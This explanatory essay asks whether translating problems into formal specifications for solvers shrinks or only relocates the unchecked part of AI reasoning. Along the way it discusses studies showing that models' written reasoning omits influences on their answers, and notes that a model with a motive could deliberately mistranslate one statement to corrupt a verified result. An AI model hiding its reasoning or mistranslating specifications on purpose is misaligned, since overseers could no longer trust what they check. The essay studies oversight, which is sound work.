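# Does translating a problem into formal language before solving it shrink the unchecked part of AI reasoning, or only move it?

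## How these systems work and what they leave unchecked

A translate-then-execute system splits the work of answering a question between a language model and an ordinary computer program. The language model writes a specification, a formal text that states the problem's facts, rules and definitions, along with the question, in a language that a machine can execute or check. The program, called the solver, is deterministic and computes the answer from that text. Some solvers are interpreters for programming languages such as Python. Others search for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Others check proofs, such as Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a small core program that checks proofs mechanically.

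The more familiar approach is free-form reasoning, also called chain of thought. The model writes out its steps in ordinary language and then gives an answer, without using a solver.

### Why free-form reasoning is hard to oversee

A supervisor can sometimes check a model's step-by-step prose line by line. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows a typical failure. The model is asked how many loaves a bakery has left after it bakes 200, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. The model adds up the sales correctly, but then subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them, and answers 62 instead of 74. A careful reader will find the mistake in those few lines, but when the reasoning runs to many pages, someone has to read all of them with the same care.

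Even that would not be enough, because the written steps may have little to do with the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a case in which a model works through a school arithmetic problem and then answers "0", a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning. The problem is harder to notice when the answer fits the steps but the model, in the words of *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), "took another road to arrive at the correct answer".

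In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer anyway. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. So how much a supervisor learns from the steps depends heavily on the task.

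Newer models have the same problem. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints, such as a suggested answer, in multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Because planted hints are artificial, these figures don't measure how often everyday reasoning misleads. Still, readers cannot assume that a model's written reasoning includes everything that affected its answer.

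### From problem text to answer

When a solver does the last step, the answer must have come from the specification, because the solver had no other input.

A person supplies the problem text. A current model usually writes a reasoning trace first, working out in prose how to set up the problem, and then writes the specification. The solver runs the specification and returns an output, which may be a number, a timetable or a verdict such as "true", "false" or "unknown". A fixed rule or a language model then turns that output into an answer in words.

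Four papers from late 2022 and 2023 established the design. The simplest version is the program-aided prompting of Gao and colleagues, in which the specification is a short Python program. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes one line for each quantity and a line that subtracts, and the Python interpreter computes the answer. To test the method, the researchers took a set of school maths problems and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Free-form accuracy fell from 65.6% to under 25%, while program-aided accuracy fell from 72.0% to about 61%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the free-form steps were nearly identical with small and large numbers, so the model had set the problem up the same way and then failed at the arithmetic. An interpreter prevents those arithmetic errors, but it would not fix the bakery problem,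 because a program that wrongly subtracts the six returned loaves still runs correctly and gives 62.

Lyu and colleagues extended the idea to several formal languages: Python for arithmetic, Datalog for facts and rules, and PDDL for planning a robot's actions. They were more interested in oversight than in scores. Because the solver executes the written chain, the answer must follow from it. The solver also improved accuracy, which fell by 50.8 percentage points on one set of maths problems when the model had to predict the answer from its own program instead.

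"Faithful" in their title means that the written chain is how the system actually reached the answer. It does not mean that the translation is faithful, in the sense that the specification means what the original text meant. The researchers guarantee faithfulness only for the solving stage, and they write in their limitations that the "Translation stage is still opaque".

The other two systems took the design from arithmetic into logic. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, connected language models to four kinds of solver and found that the advantage over free-form reasoning grew as puzzles needed more steps of deduction. They noted that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". When a specification would not run, the system fell back on free-form reasoning. On questions from the US law school admission test, GPT-4's first attempt failed to run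 about two times in three, so the system answered most of those questions without a solver.

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had the model translate each sentence into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". The theorem prover Prover9 then returned True, False or Uncertain, and the system took a majority vote over ten translations. With GPT-4 on a set of expert-written problems, this scored about the same as free-form reasoning (72.5% against 75.3%). Its True and False answers were right more often (93% against 81%), but it missed more of the questions whose correct answer was True or False.

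This is because the faulty translations tended to lose information and seldom invented any. One problem included the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. The specification left out that Harry is a person, so the prover could not apply the rule and returned Uncertain. That kind of failure is fairly harmless, but a faulty translation can also yield a proof of something false.

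Reasoning models have since largely replaced these systems, according to *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). The newer models write a long trace and then a program for Python, a planner or the constraint solver Z3.

### Who may enter the lab

Take this text: "Staff may enter the lab only if they have been trained. Bo has been trained. May Bo enter?"

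"Only if" makes training a requirement for entry, but it doesn't say that training is enough. Bo may also need a key or a supervisor in the room. In logic, "A → B" means "if A, then B", and it is false only when A is true and B is false. The rule therefore becomes "may enter → trained". If a model writes "trained → may enter" instead, it has formalized a different problem.

| | Faithful specification | Reversed specification |
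|---|---|---|
| Rule, for every person x | MayEnter(x) → Trained(x) | Trained(x) → MayEnter(x) |
| Fact | Trained(Bo) | Trained(Bo) |
| Question | MayEnter(Bo)? | MayEnter(Bo)? |
| Solver output | Unknown | True |
| Answer in words | The rules do not settle it. | Yes, Bo may enter. |

With the faithful specification, the solver looks for a proof that Bo may enter and a proof that Bo may not, and finds neither. Two situations fit the specification. Bo has the training in both but may enter in only one, so neither answer follows.

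With the reversed specification, the solver substitutes Bo for x, finds Trained(Bo) among the facts, and derives MayEnter(Bo) in one step. It returns "true" with a logically valid proof.

Both of the solver's derivations are valid, meaning that each follows by the rules of the formal language from the specification it was given, but only one of the translations is faithful. A supervisor who checked the second proof line by line would find nothing wrong with it, and Bo would enter the lab.

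*Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) lists this mistake among the frequent ones made by students learning to write logic. Given that Bob only goes to the cinema if Celine does, many students write "Celine → Bob" instead of "Bob → Celine". GPT-4 made a similar mistake in a golf puzzle that Pan and colleagues reproduce. In the puzzle, Dan finished second and above Eve, but the model wrote the constraint the wrong way round, which puts Eve first instead of third.

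Free-form reasoning doesn't protect against this slip either. Olausson and colleagues show GPT-4 inferring that Mike has a certain visa because students with that visa must apply for a work permit and Mike must apply for one. A solver will never make that inference, but the translator can still write the rule backwards before passing it to the solver.

The solver's acceptance of a specification does not help catch the error either, because both versions of the lab rule are well-formed and neither produces an error message. A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the specification is right. Suppose the model keeps the word "staff" and writes the rule, still reversed, as "staff and trained → may enter", but does not record that Bo is on the staff, which the text only implies. The solver cannot apply the rule to Bo and returns "unknown", which is the right answer even though the specification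 contains two mistakes. *LOGICPO* (2025) contains a real case of this kind, in which a model translated an "either-or" sentence with a logical "or" that also allows both, and the final label was still correct.

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a result satisfies the specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification is the right one. The reversed lab rule passes verification but fails validation.

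AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that turns a company's policy documents into logical rules and uses them to check a chatbot's replies. The results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes separate tests for whether the rules are correct and whether the translation from language into logic is accurate.

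AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* tells users to compare the generated rules with the original document every time, because a language model that rewrites a policy as rules can invent some, misread conditions or drop exceptions. Small details can also cause errors. If an employee writes "I've worked here for 2 years" and the formal variable counts months, the translation may record 2 instead of 24. The employee can then be denied parental leave even if every later deduction is valid.

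### Where unchecked work can sit

The solver does the deduction, but three other steps can go unchecked: the reasoning written before the specification, the translation into formal language, and the interpretation of the solver's result in words.

In the tests of Amonkar and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a reasoning trace averaging 26,572 tokens (words or pieces of words) before its program, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote one averaging 1,892. The trace has all the weaknesses of other free-form reasoning, and models often work out the whole answer in it. A model can then copy a conclusion from the trace into the specification as if it were part of the problem. For example, it might reason that Bo has had the training and so may enter, and then write MayEnter(Bo) as a fact. The solver would return "true" without having to deduce anything.

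To translate a problem, the model must often add information that the problem text does not contain. When the system of Lyu and colleagues is asked whether a pear would sink in water, the language model supplies the densities of pears and water, and the solver only compares them. A supervisor cannot check those densities against the question, because the question doesn't give them. In another of their examples, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on a step that wrongly stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

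Reading the solver's output back into ordinary language is usually trivial. For plain verdicts, Pan and colleagues use a fixed table that maps each output to "true", "false" or "unknown". A timetable or a ranking takes more interpretation, and a language model may word the answer. In the lab example, "unknown" means that the rules don't settle whether Bo may enter, so "No, Bo may not enter" would misread a correct result. Olausson and colleagues quote GPT-4 making this mistake in free-form reasoning. It found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and concluded that the statement was false, when the correct label was "uncertain". A model that words a solver's output could make the same mistake even after a flawless derivation.

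With free-form reasoning, every step from the problem to the answer goes unchecked unless a person reads it. A translate-then-execute system removes the deduction from the unchecked part, but the trace, the translation and the reading back of the result remain in it. Is this remaining part smaller, easier to check, or just in a different place?

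## The view that it leaves less to check

The argument that translation shrinks the unchecked part of the reasoning comes mainly from people who work with proof checkers. It is clearest in mathematics, where a proof can be thousands of times longer than the claim it supports.

### A long proof of a short statement

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that checking mathematics has two parts, and that a machine can do the longer one. The argument responds to a worry raised in April 2026, when researchers in Brando Miranda's lab were discussing whether AI assistants improve their work or only make them feel productive. One of them worried that models write text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. Miranda answered that this worry treats checking as a single job, in which one person has to read everything.

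His example is Fermat's Last Theorem: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is too long and intricate for most people to audit, but the statement fits on one line. If someone writes both in Lean, Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of the proof. A person then has to check only that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, which requires understanding the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it.

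The example became real a few months later, when Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Several mathematicians had worked for two months on an earlier version, presented in 1993, before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. Claude's version has about 13 million lines. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Compiling the code and running the standard checking tool on it do not require reading all 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, did both himself, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports.

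The proof passes through 29,511 theorems, many of them about objects far more advanced than whole numbers, and Claude wrote those statements too. A badly chosen definition would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse that part of the proof, but it could not make the final result wrong. The final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and the kernel has checked the deductions that lead to it.

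The assumptions do need checking. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and Claude's proof uses only the three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a bug outside the kernel. The only visible sign of the problem was a fourth axiom on that list. People also have to trust the kernel itself, and Lean's July release notes (2026) describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove anything.

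Fermat's theorem is a favourable case. Its statement needs almost no definitions, a person wrote it, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's community library. In a translate-then-execute system, the model writes the statement, and often there is no trusted version to compare it with. Most research mathematics also needs more definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that in ten results OpenAI published in August 2026, the statements made up only 0.26% of the Lean text but came with 218 definitions of their own.

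In a second essay, Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, turned the argument against QEDBench, a benchmark that measures how well language models grade university-level proofs written in prose. Its makers spent more than 1,000 hours of expert grading on it, and found that the models graded leniently and gave credit for authoritative-looking typesetting. Miranda thinks they measured the wrong skill. His argument runs as follows:

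1. People want a model to grade a prose proof only because the proof is too long for a person to audit.
2. If someone translates the theorem's statement faithfully into Lean, an AI agent can look for a formal proof. He regards this as the easier part.
3. The kernel checks whatever the agent finds, at no cost in human time. Several model judges can share a mistake and agree with each other, but the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on anyone's training data.
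4. A judge is then needed for one question, which is whether the formal statement is what the person meant.

For *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on estimating mathematical models of systems from data, the researchers wrote their Lean code with an AI assistant, reviewed the statements against their original results, and left the step-by-step checking to Lean's kernel. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes comparing a statement with the intended claim as a much smaller job than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

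### Verified software

Software engineers have a similar hope. They can write a specification of what a program should do and then prove that the program always does it, but the proofs have taken an enormous amount of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

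Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such proofs cheap to produce and bring them into ordinary software engineering. A language model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, since the checker rejects a bad proof and the model can try again. Engineers could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read compiled machine code. He accepted that writing the specification would become the hard part, and that details could get lost in translation between ordinary and formal language. But he still called this "progress", because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

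That comparison is with writing a proof by hand, which almost nobody did. For oversight, it is more useful to compare reading the specification with reading the code. A specification of seL4 saves a reviewer effort only if it is shorter or clearer than the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

The technical half of the prediction is holding up well. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the turning point in late 2025, when the best models became good enough at formal proof. Specialists in formal methods and programming languages now routinely formalize their definitions and results, which only a few expert groups would have tried several years earlier. But this evidence covers only specialists, and Kleppmann was predicting a change across the whole industry.

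In early 2026, an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte gives back the original. A reviewer would read this theorem instead of the code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), an essay by Lean's creator, states it in a few lines that most programmers could follow with a little help. They would also have to notice how much it leaves unproved, because the same theorem would hold for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged.

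De Moura also suggests a way to write specifications that programmers can read. A person and an AI write a slow, simple program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result, so the reviewer reads only the simple program.

### Confining the errors

A proof that code meets its specification completes verification but not validation, the check that the specification itself is right. Any remaining fault must come from a mismatch between the specification and the world, or from something the proof assumes, such as working hardware. A proof therefore helps partly by narrowing where people still have to look.

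*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of this on the verified zlib. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it.

The search found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume to be correct. The other was in the program's unverified code for reading archive files. An earlier study of CompCert, a verified compiler, similarly found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end and none in its verified optimization passes.

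These tests support the idea that errors are concentrated outside the proof. But they checked for crashes and memory errors, which are easy to recognize without knowing what the user wanted. A specification that misstates what the user wanted usually causes neither, so these tests could miss it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

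One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Without this model, a verifier could prove which orders the system accepts, but not whether those orders are dangerous.

When the verifier produces a formal proof, people need to understand the specification, the world model and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. They don't have to understand the AI or the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the paper's coauthors, describes the software version, which he calls "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and its proof, and a small checker confirms the proof.

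Dalrymple and colleagues also expect political benefits. Regulators and the public could inspect a written specification and object to it. Rival companies or countries could check the same proof without trusting each other. Once a good specification exists, developers could verify the next system against it with much less work.

They acknowledge several difficulties. "Harm" is vague and has disputed edge cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimizes against it. Human behaviour may be too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them short. A model of how molecules cause disease would be much longer than the one-line statement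 of Fermat's theorem.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme that grew out of these ideas. Its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore builds tools that help people write and audit specifications, for instance by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. The agency has also become less hopeful that countries will soon agree to let powerful AI act only through verified gatekeepers, and has moved £18 million from training models to building tools.

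### Four separate advantages

These arguments combine several advantages, and a system can have one without the others.

The best-known argument for this view is that people have fewer statements to check. How many fewer depends on how long the deduction is compared with the specification. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer than its statement. The lab rule from the previous section needs three formal lines and only one step of deduction, so translating it doesn't reduce what a reader has to check. School maths problems are similar, since the program often has about one line for each step the model would have written in prose.

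Deterministic execution helps even when the specification is long. A solver given the same specification twice returns the same answer, and it avoids the arithmetic errors that Gao and colleagues found in free-form reasoning.

A specification is also explicit, so people can store, test and reuse it. If a company formalizes its lab rule once, it can apply the same line to every employee, and one review of that line serves every case. Free-form reasoning starts again with every question, so a reviewer who checks Bo's case learns little about the next one. But if the stored rule is backwards, the system gives the wrong answer to everyone the rule covers, although such a consistent error may be easier to notice than an occasional one.

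Finally, formal translation makes mistakes easier to locate. If the solver's answer is that Bo may enter the lab when he may not, the mistake must be in the rule, the recorded fact or the question, unless the solver has a bug or someone misread its output. De Moura makes the same point about verified software, where an auditor can find out which assumption failed. With free-form reasoning, the written steps may not show the cause.

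### A step-count model

A simple calculation shows how large the first advantage could be. Suppose a model reasons in forty free-form steps and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Now suppose the model translates the problem into six formal statements and a solver does the rest. Translation may be harder than an ordinary step, so suppose the model gets each statement wrong 2% of the time. The chance that all six are right is 0.98⁶, or about 89%.

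The error rates are invented, so it's worth seeing what happens when they change.

| What could be wrong | Error rate for each | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 free-form steps | 1% | 67% |
| 400 free-form steps | 1% | 2% |
| 6 translated statements | 2% | 89% |
| 12 translated statements | 2% | 78% |
| 20 translated statements | 2% | 67% |
| 40 translated statements | 2% | 45% |
| 6 translated statements | 6.5% | 67% |

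Translation loses its advantage over forty free-form steps when the problem takes about twenty statements to translate, or six if the model gets 6.5% of them wrong. As a rule of thumb, the better method is the one with fewer expected errors, which is the number of steps or statements multiplied by the error rate for each. Translation helps most with long deductions, because going from forty steps to 400 makes the free-form argument unreliable but doesn't affect the translated one.

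Human review widens the difference. Suppose a reviewer has time to read six items carefully and corrects half of the errors in them. Reading six of the forty free-form steps raises the chance of a fully correct argument from 67% to 69%. Reading all six translated statements raises it from 89% to 94%.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for a different risk. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, then a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, even a perfect proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety.

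The step-count model assumes that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the answer, but neither assumption is quite true. A model that misreads "only if" will probably misread it throughout a document, so errors cluster. Models writing in prose also sometimes correct their own mistakes, so forty steps of prose are more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. When the problem is translated first, the solver rejects some bad specifications, and a specification with mistakes can still give the right answer.

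Other findings cast doubt on the numbers used in the calculation. A reader may have to check sixty statements instead of six once the definitions behind them are included, and may catch far fewer than half of the errors. The model may also work through all forty steps in its reasoning trace before it translates anything, and carry a mistake from there into the specification. If the model has a reason to mistranslate, its errors aren't random, and mistranslating one well-chosen statement is enough to make the result wrong.

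### What Miranda concedes

Miranda doesn't claim that translation is easy. He considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, presumably because the proof makes people trust the statement. He also expects the bad habits that started the discussion in his lab to continue, since someone who skims a model's prose can also skim its Lean statements and feel sure of a result without understanding it.

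He is unusually optimistic about how much people can formalize, and thinks even love has a structure that mathematics could express, while Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious about formalizing "harm". He accepts a theoretical limit, since some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, but doubts anyone can tell whether it matters for the real world.

In his second essay, Miranda cites VeriBench, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can write a formal theorem that covers everything it is supposed to cover. His most important concession is that, as of June 2026, agents mostly could not. His proposal therefore gives the machine the part it already does well and leaves people to check the part it does badly. He writes that this "relocates" the human and the judge to the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, rather than removing them.

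## The view that it only moves the problem

Critics of formal verification also say it moves the problem, but they mean this as an objection. They argue that the hard question was always whether a formal text matches the world, and that no proof can answer it.

### One question becomes two

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a post from early 2026, proposes using formal methods to audit the work of very capable AI systems that may have goals their developers didn't intend. The post concedes that AI-written code could meet every stated safety condition and still be dangerous in some way nobody thought to specify. It says that better tools for writing specifications are missing and that most of the other work depends on them.

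One reader replied that the situation was worse than that, because better tooling "conserves the problem and relocates it". Formalization takes one hard question, whether a claim is true of the world, and splits it in two:

1. Does the claim follow from the specification? A machine can check this.
2. Does the specification capture the world? Nobody can ever check this from inside the formal system.

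The post's author agreed with all of it. The reader concluded that research should turn from verification to validation, not that formal methods were pointless.

In the lab example, running the solver settles the first question. The second is whether training is only required for entry or is enough on its own to get someone in. To answer that, someone has to read the original rule, ask whoever wrote it, or watch who gets turned away.

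For a translate-then-execute system, the second question has two parts, because the specification can misstate the text and the text can misstate the facts. A school maths problem about a bakery carries only the first risk, since the bakery exists only in the text. A company's leave policy carries both, since the written policy may be out of date, but an outdated policy would also mislead a model reasoning in prose.

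### Why a second formal check doesn't settle it

One remedy is to have a machine check the translation too. Suppose someone doubts the formula MayEnter(x) → Trained(x). They restate the lab's intention as "people without training may not enter" and formalize that as ¬Trained(x) → ¬MayEnter(x), where "¬" means "not". A prover confirms that the two formulas are equivalent. The same check would have caught the reversed rule, Trained(x) → MayEnter(x), which is equivalent to neither.

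But the second formula is a translation too. If its writer had misunderstood the lab's rule, the prover would only have compared the first formula with a mistaken one. Any further formula written as a check would have the same weakness. A prover can only compare formal texts with each other, so it can't check a formula against what the managers intended.

So the regress has to end in something other than a proof. Someone reads a formula and judges that it matches what the lab meant, or tests it on people with an undisputed right to enter. Paulson (2025) treats this as ordinary practice in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. For instance, people who verify a security system usually assume that nobody can break its encryption. They have to address every such assumption somehow, "though not necessarily by formal verification".

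Another regress, about who verifies the verifier, is less serious. McCarthy (1989), in the draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, points out that the verifier is a single program, so if many people rely on it, checking it can be worth a great deal of human work. Translations don't have this advantage because each new problem needs its own. For specifications that misdescribe what the customer wanted, McCarthy suggests redundancy, which the second lab formula provides.

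### The argument before language models

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this argument almost in passing in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Their main objection to program verification was that it lacks the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a theorem. Colleagues read a mathematical proof, restate it, use it and generalize it, but nobody would ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

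That part has not held up well. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if one were ever built, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but engineers have since verified compilers and the core of an operating system. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when the editor of a collection of classic papers included theirs, one of the editor's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

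De Millo and colleagues' passing remark has held up better. They thought it self-evident that, because people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". They said they would not object to verification on these grounds, since they had nothing against informal steps.

They added that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. In practice, programmers adjust each in response to the other. Likewise, if one model wrote both lab formulas after misreading "only if", the formulas would agree and both would be wrong.

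They also claim that the specifications of real systems, unlike the short, stable ones of textbook algorithms, change constantly and are often about as long as the systems themselves. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. This claim comes closer to showing that formalization gains nothing, but the length of a specification varies from one system to the next.

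*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, is about the gap between formal texts and the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

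Smith concluded that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model of the world, and that model leaves most things out. The proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. If the designers forgot the moon, it is missing from both, and the proof still succeeds. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

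In his smaller example, which uses only arithmetic, a specification requires a program to take a number C and return two numbers, A and B, with A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It will return 1 and C for every input, and the proof is valid. If someone amends the specification to exclude 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

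The factoring mistake was easier to find because one test input exposed it, while the moon's echo appeared only once the station was in service. Smith argues that a simulation can't replace that kind of experience, because it relies on a model of the world too. He still sees some value in proofs, because trying to construct one makes people spell out their model, and they often find bugs as they do so.

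### Fetzer and his critics

The philosopher James Fetzer placed the gap elsewhere, between an algorithm and the physical machine that runs it. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure. But he held that a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and that a completely reliable guarantee for such a program is "not even a theoretical possibility". *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) went further and held that a correctness proof for an algorithm "cannot be relevant" to what happens when a real computer runs it.

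Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised one. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare as writing that people could in principle discover all the consequences of running a program "by means of purely deductive reasoning". In his answer to Ardis and colleagues, Fetzer also denied ever having called verification useless. He objected only to pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform.

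Barwise accepted that the gap exists but denied that it was special to computing. In all applied mathematics, people prove things about a model and cannot prove that the model fits the world, yet they can have good reasons to trust it. He thought models of programs and computers were better than most.

That is a good answer to Fetzer, who points to the gap between a program and the machine that runs it, because engineers know very well how a logic gate behaves. It is a weaker answer to Smith, because engineers may know much less about what a customer wants or what will appear on a radar screen.

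McCarthy separated these cases with the example of a program that directs aircraft to land. One specification covers the program's outputs, such as clearing an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. A second specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio link and whether the pilots obey. With a mathematical theory of all those things, someone could prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second. But the theory would have to be right, so someone would still need to check that it matches the world.

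### Modern versions

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, applied the argument to Guaranteed Safe AI in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

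Hatfield-Dodds's main example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro about machines that make DNA. He read it as requiring the machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied that they had never proposed this. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that an AI can't make the machine produce anything else. That is much easier to prove. The judgement about what is safe moves to the board, as the critics predict, but the board can make it slowly, in the open, and once for all machines. The drawback is that the machine won't make any harmless sequence that the board hasn't yet considered.

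*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* recommends an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification. Dickson makes the broader objection that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems if engineers design new ones to be verifiable.

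Formal translation helps with checking what a system does itself, but much less with checking its effects on other systems. A programmer can prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is far harder even to state formally that none of a program's ordinary-looking requests will trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, raises a different difficulty. In its example, aliens will spare humanity only if it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a large compiler, within a year. This would be extremely expensive but possible, because people already know how to specify and verify a compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could start, because no one can formally specify what a web browser is.

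The company ran into this problem when it spent several years formalizing PDF. Programs that open PDF files try to repair faulty ones, each in a slightly different way, and in a large collection most files are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The finished specification matched neither what existing programs do nor what the company thought they should do. Clients had similar trouble. When asked whether their system should allow some behaviour, they would say they had never thought about it.

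This goes beyond the regress, which assumes a definite intention for the specification to match. Suppose the lab's managers never considered whether a trained visitor needs an escort. A model that formalizes their rule may have to decide this itself, and its decision will then look like part of the rule.

Galois is more optimistic about compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels. These have natural specifications, so easily produced AI proofs could get them verified quickly. Galois expects progress to stall after these easy cases, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," and it doubts that building every other system from a rigorous specification, roughly what Omohundro wants, would be worth the effort.

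### Proofs of something else

Some failures occur even when the intention is clear. In January 2026, Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, and a co-author described several. One begins with a badly chosen definition. Someone translates Python programs into Lean and proves that the translation preserves their meaning, but the theorem assumes that every program eventually finishes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a program that runs forever, which may be the fault the user was worried about.

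The extreme case is a specification that is always true. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, uses one to refute the literal claim that program verification is impossible. Every program satisfies such a specification, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but the proof would be the same for a good program and a terrible one. A specification is called vacuous if it is so weak, contradictory or circular that satisfying it shows nothing.

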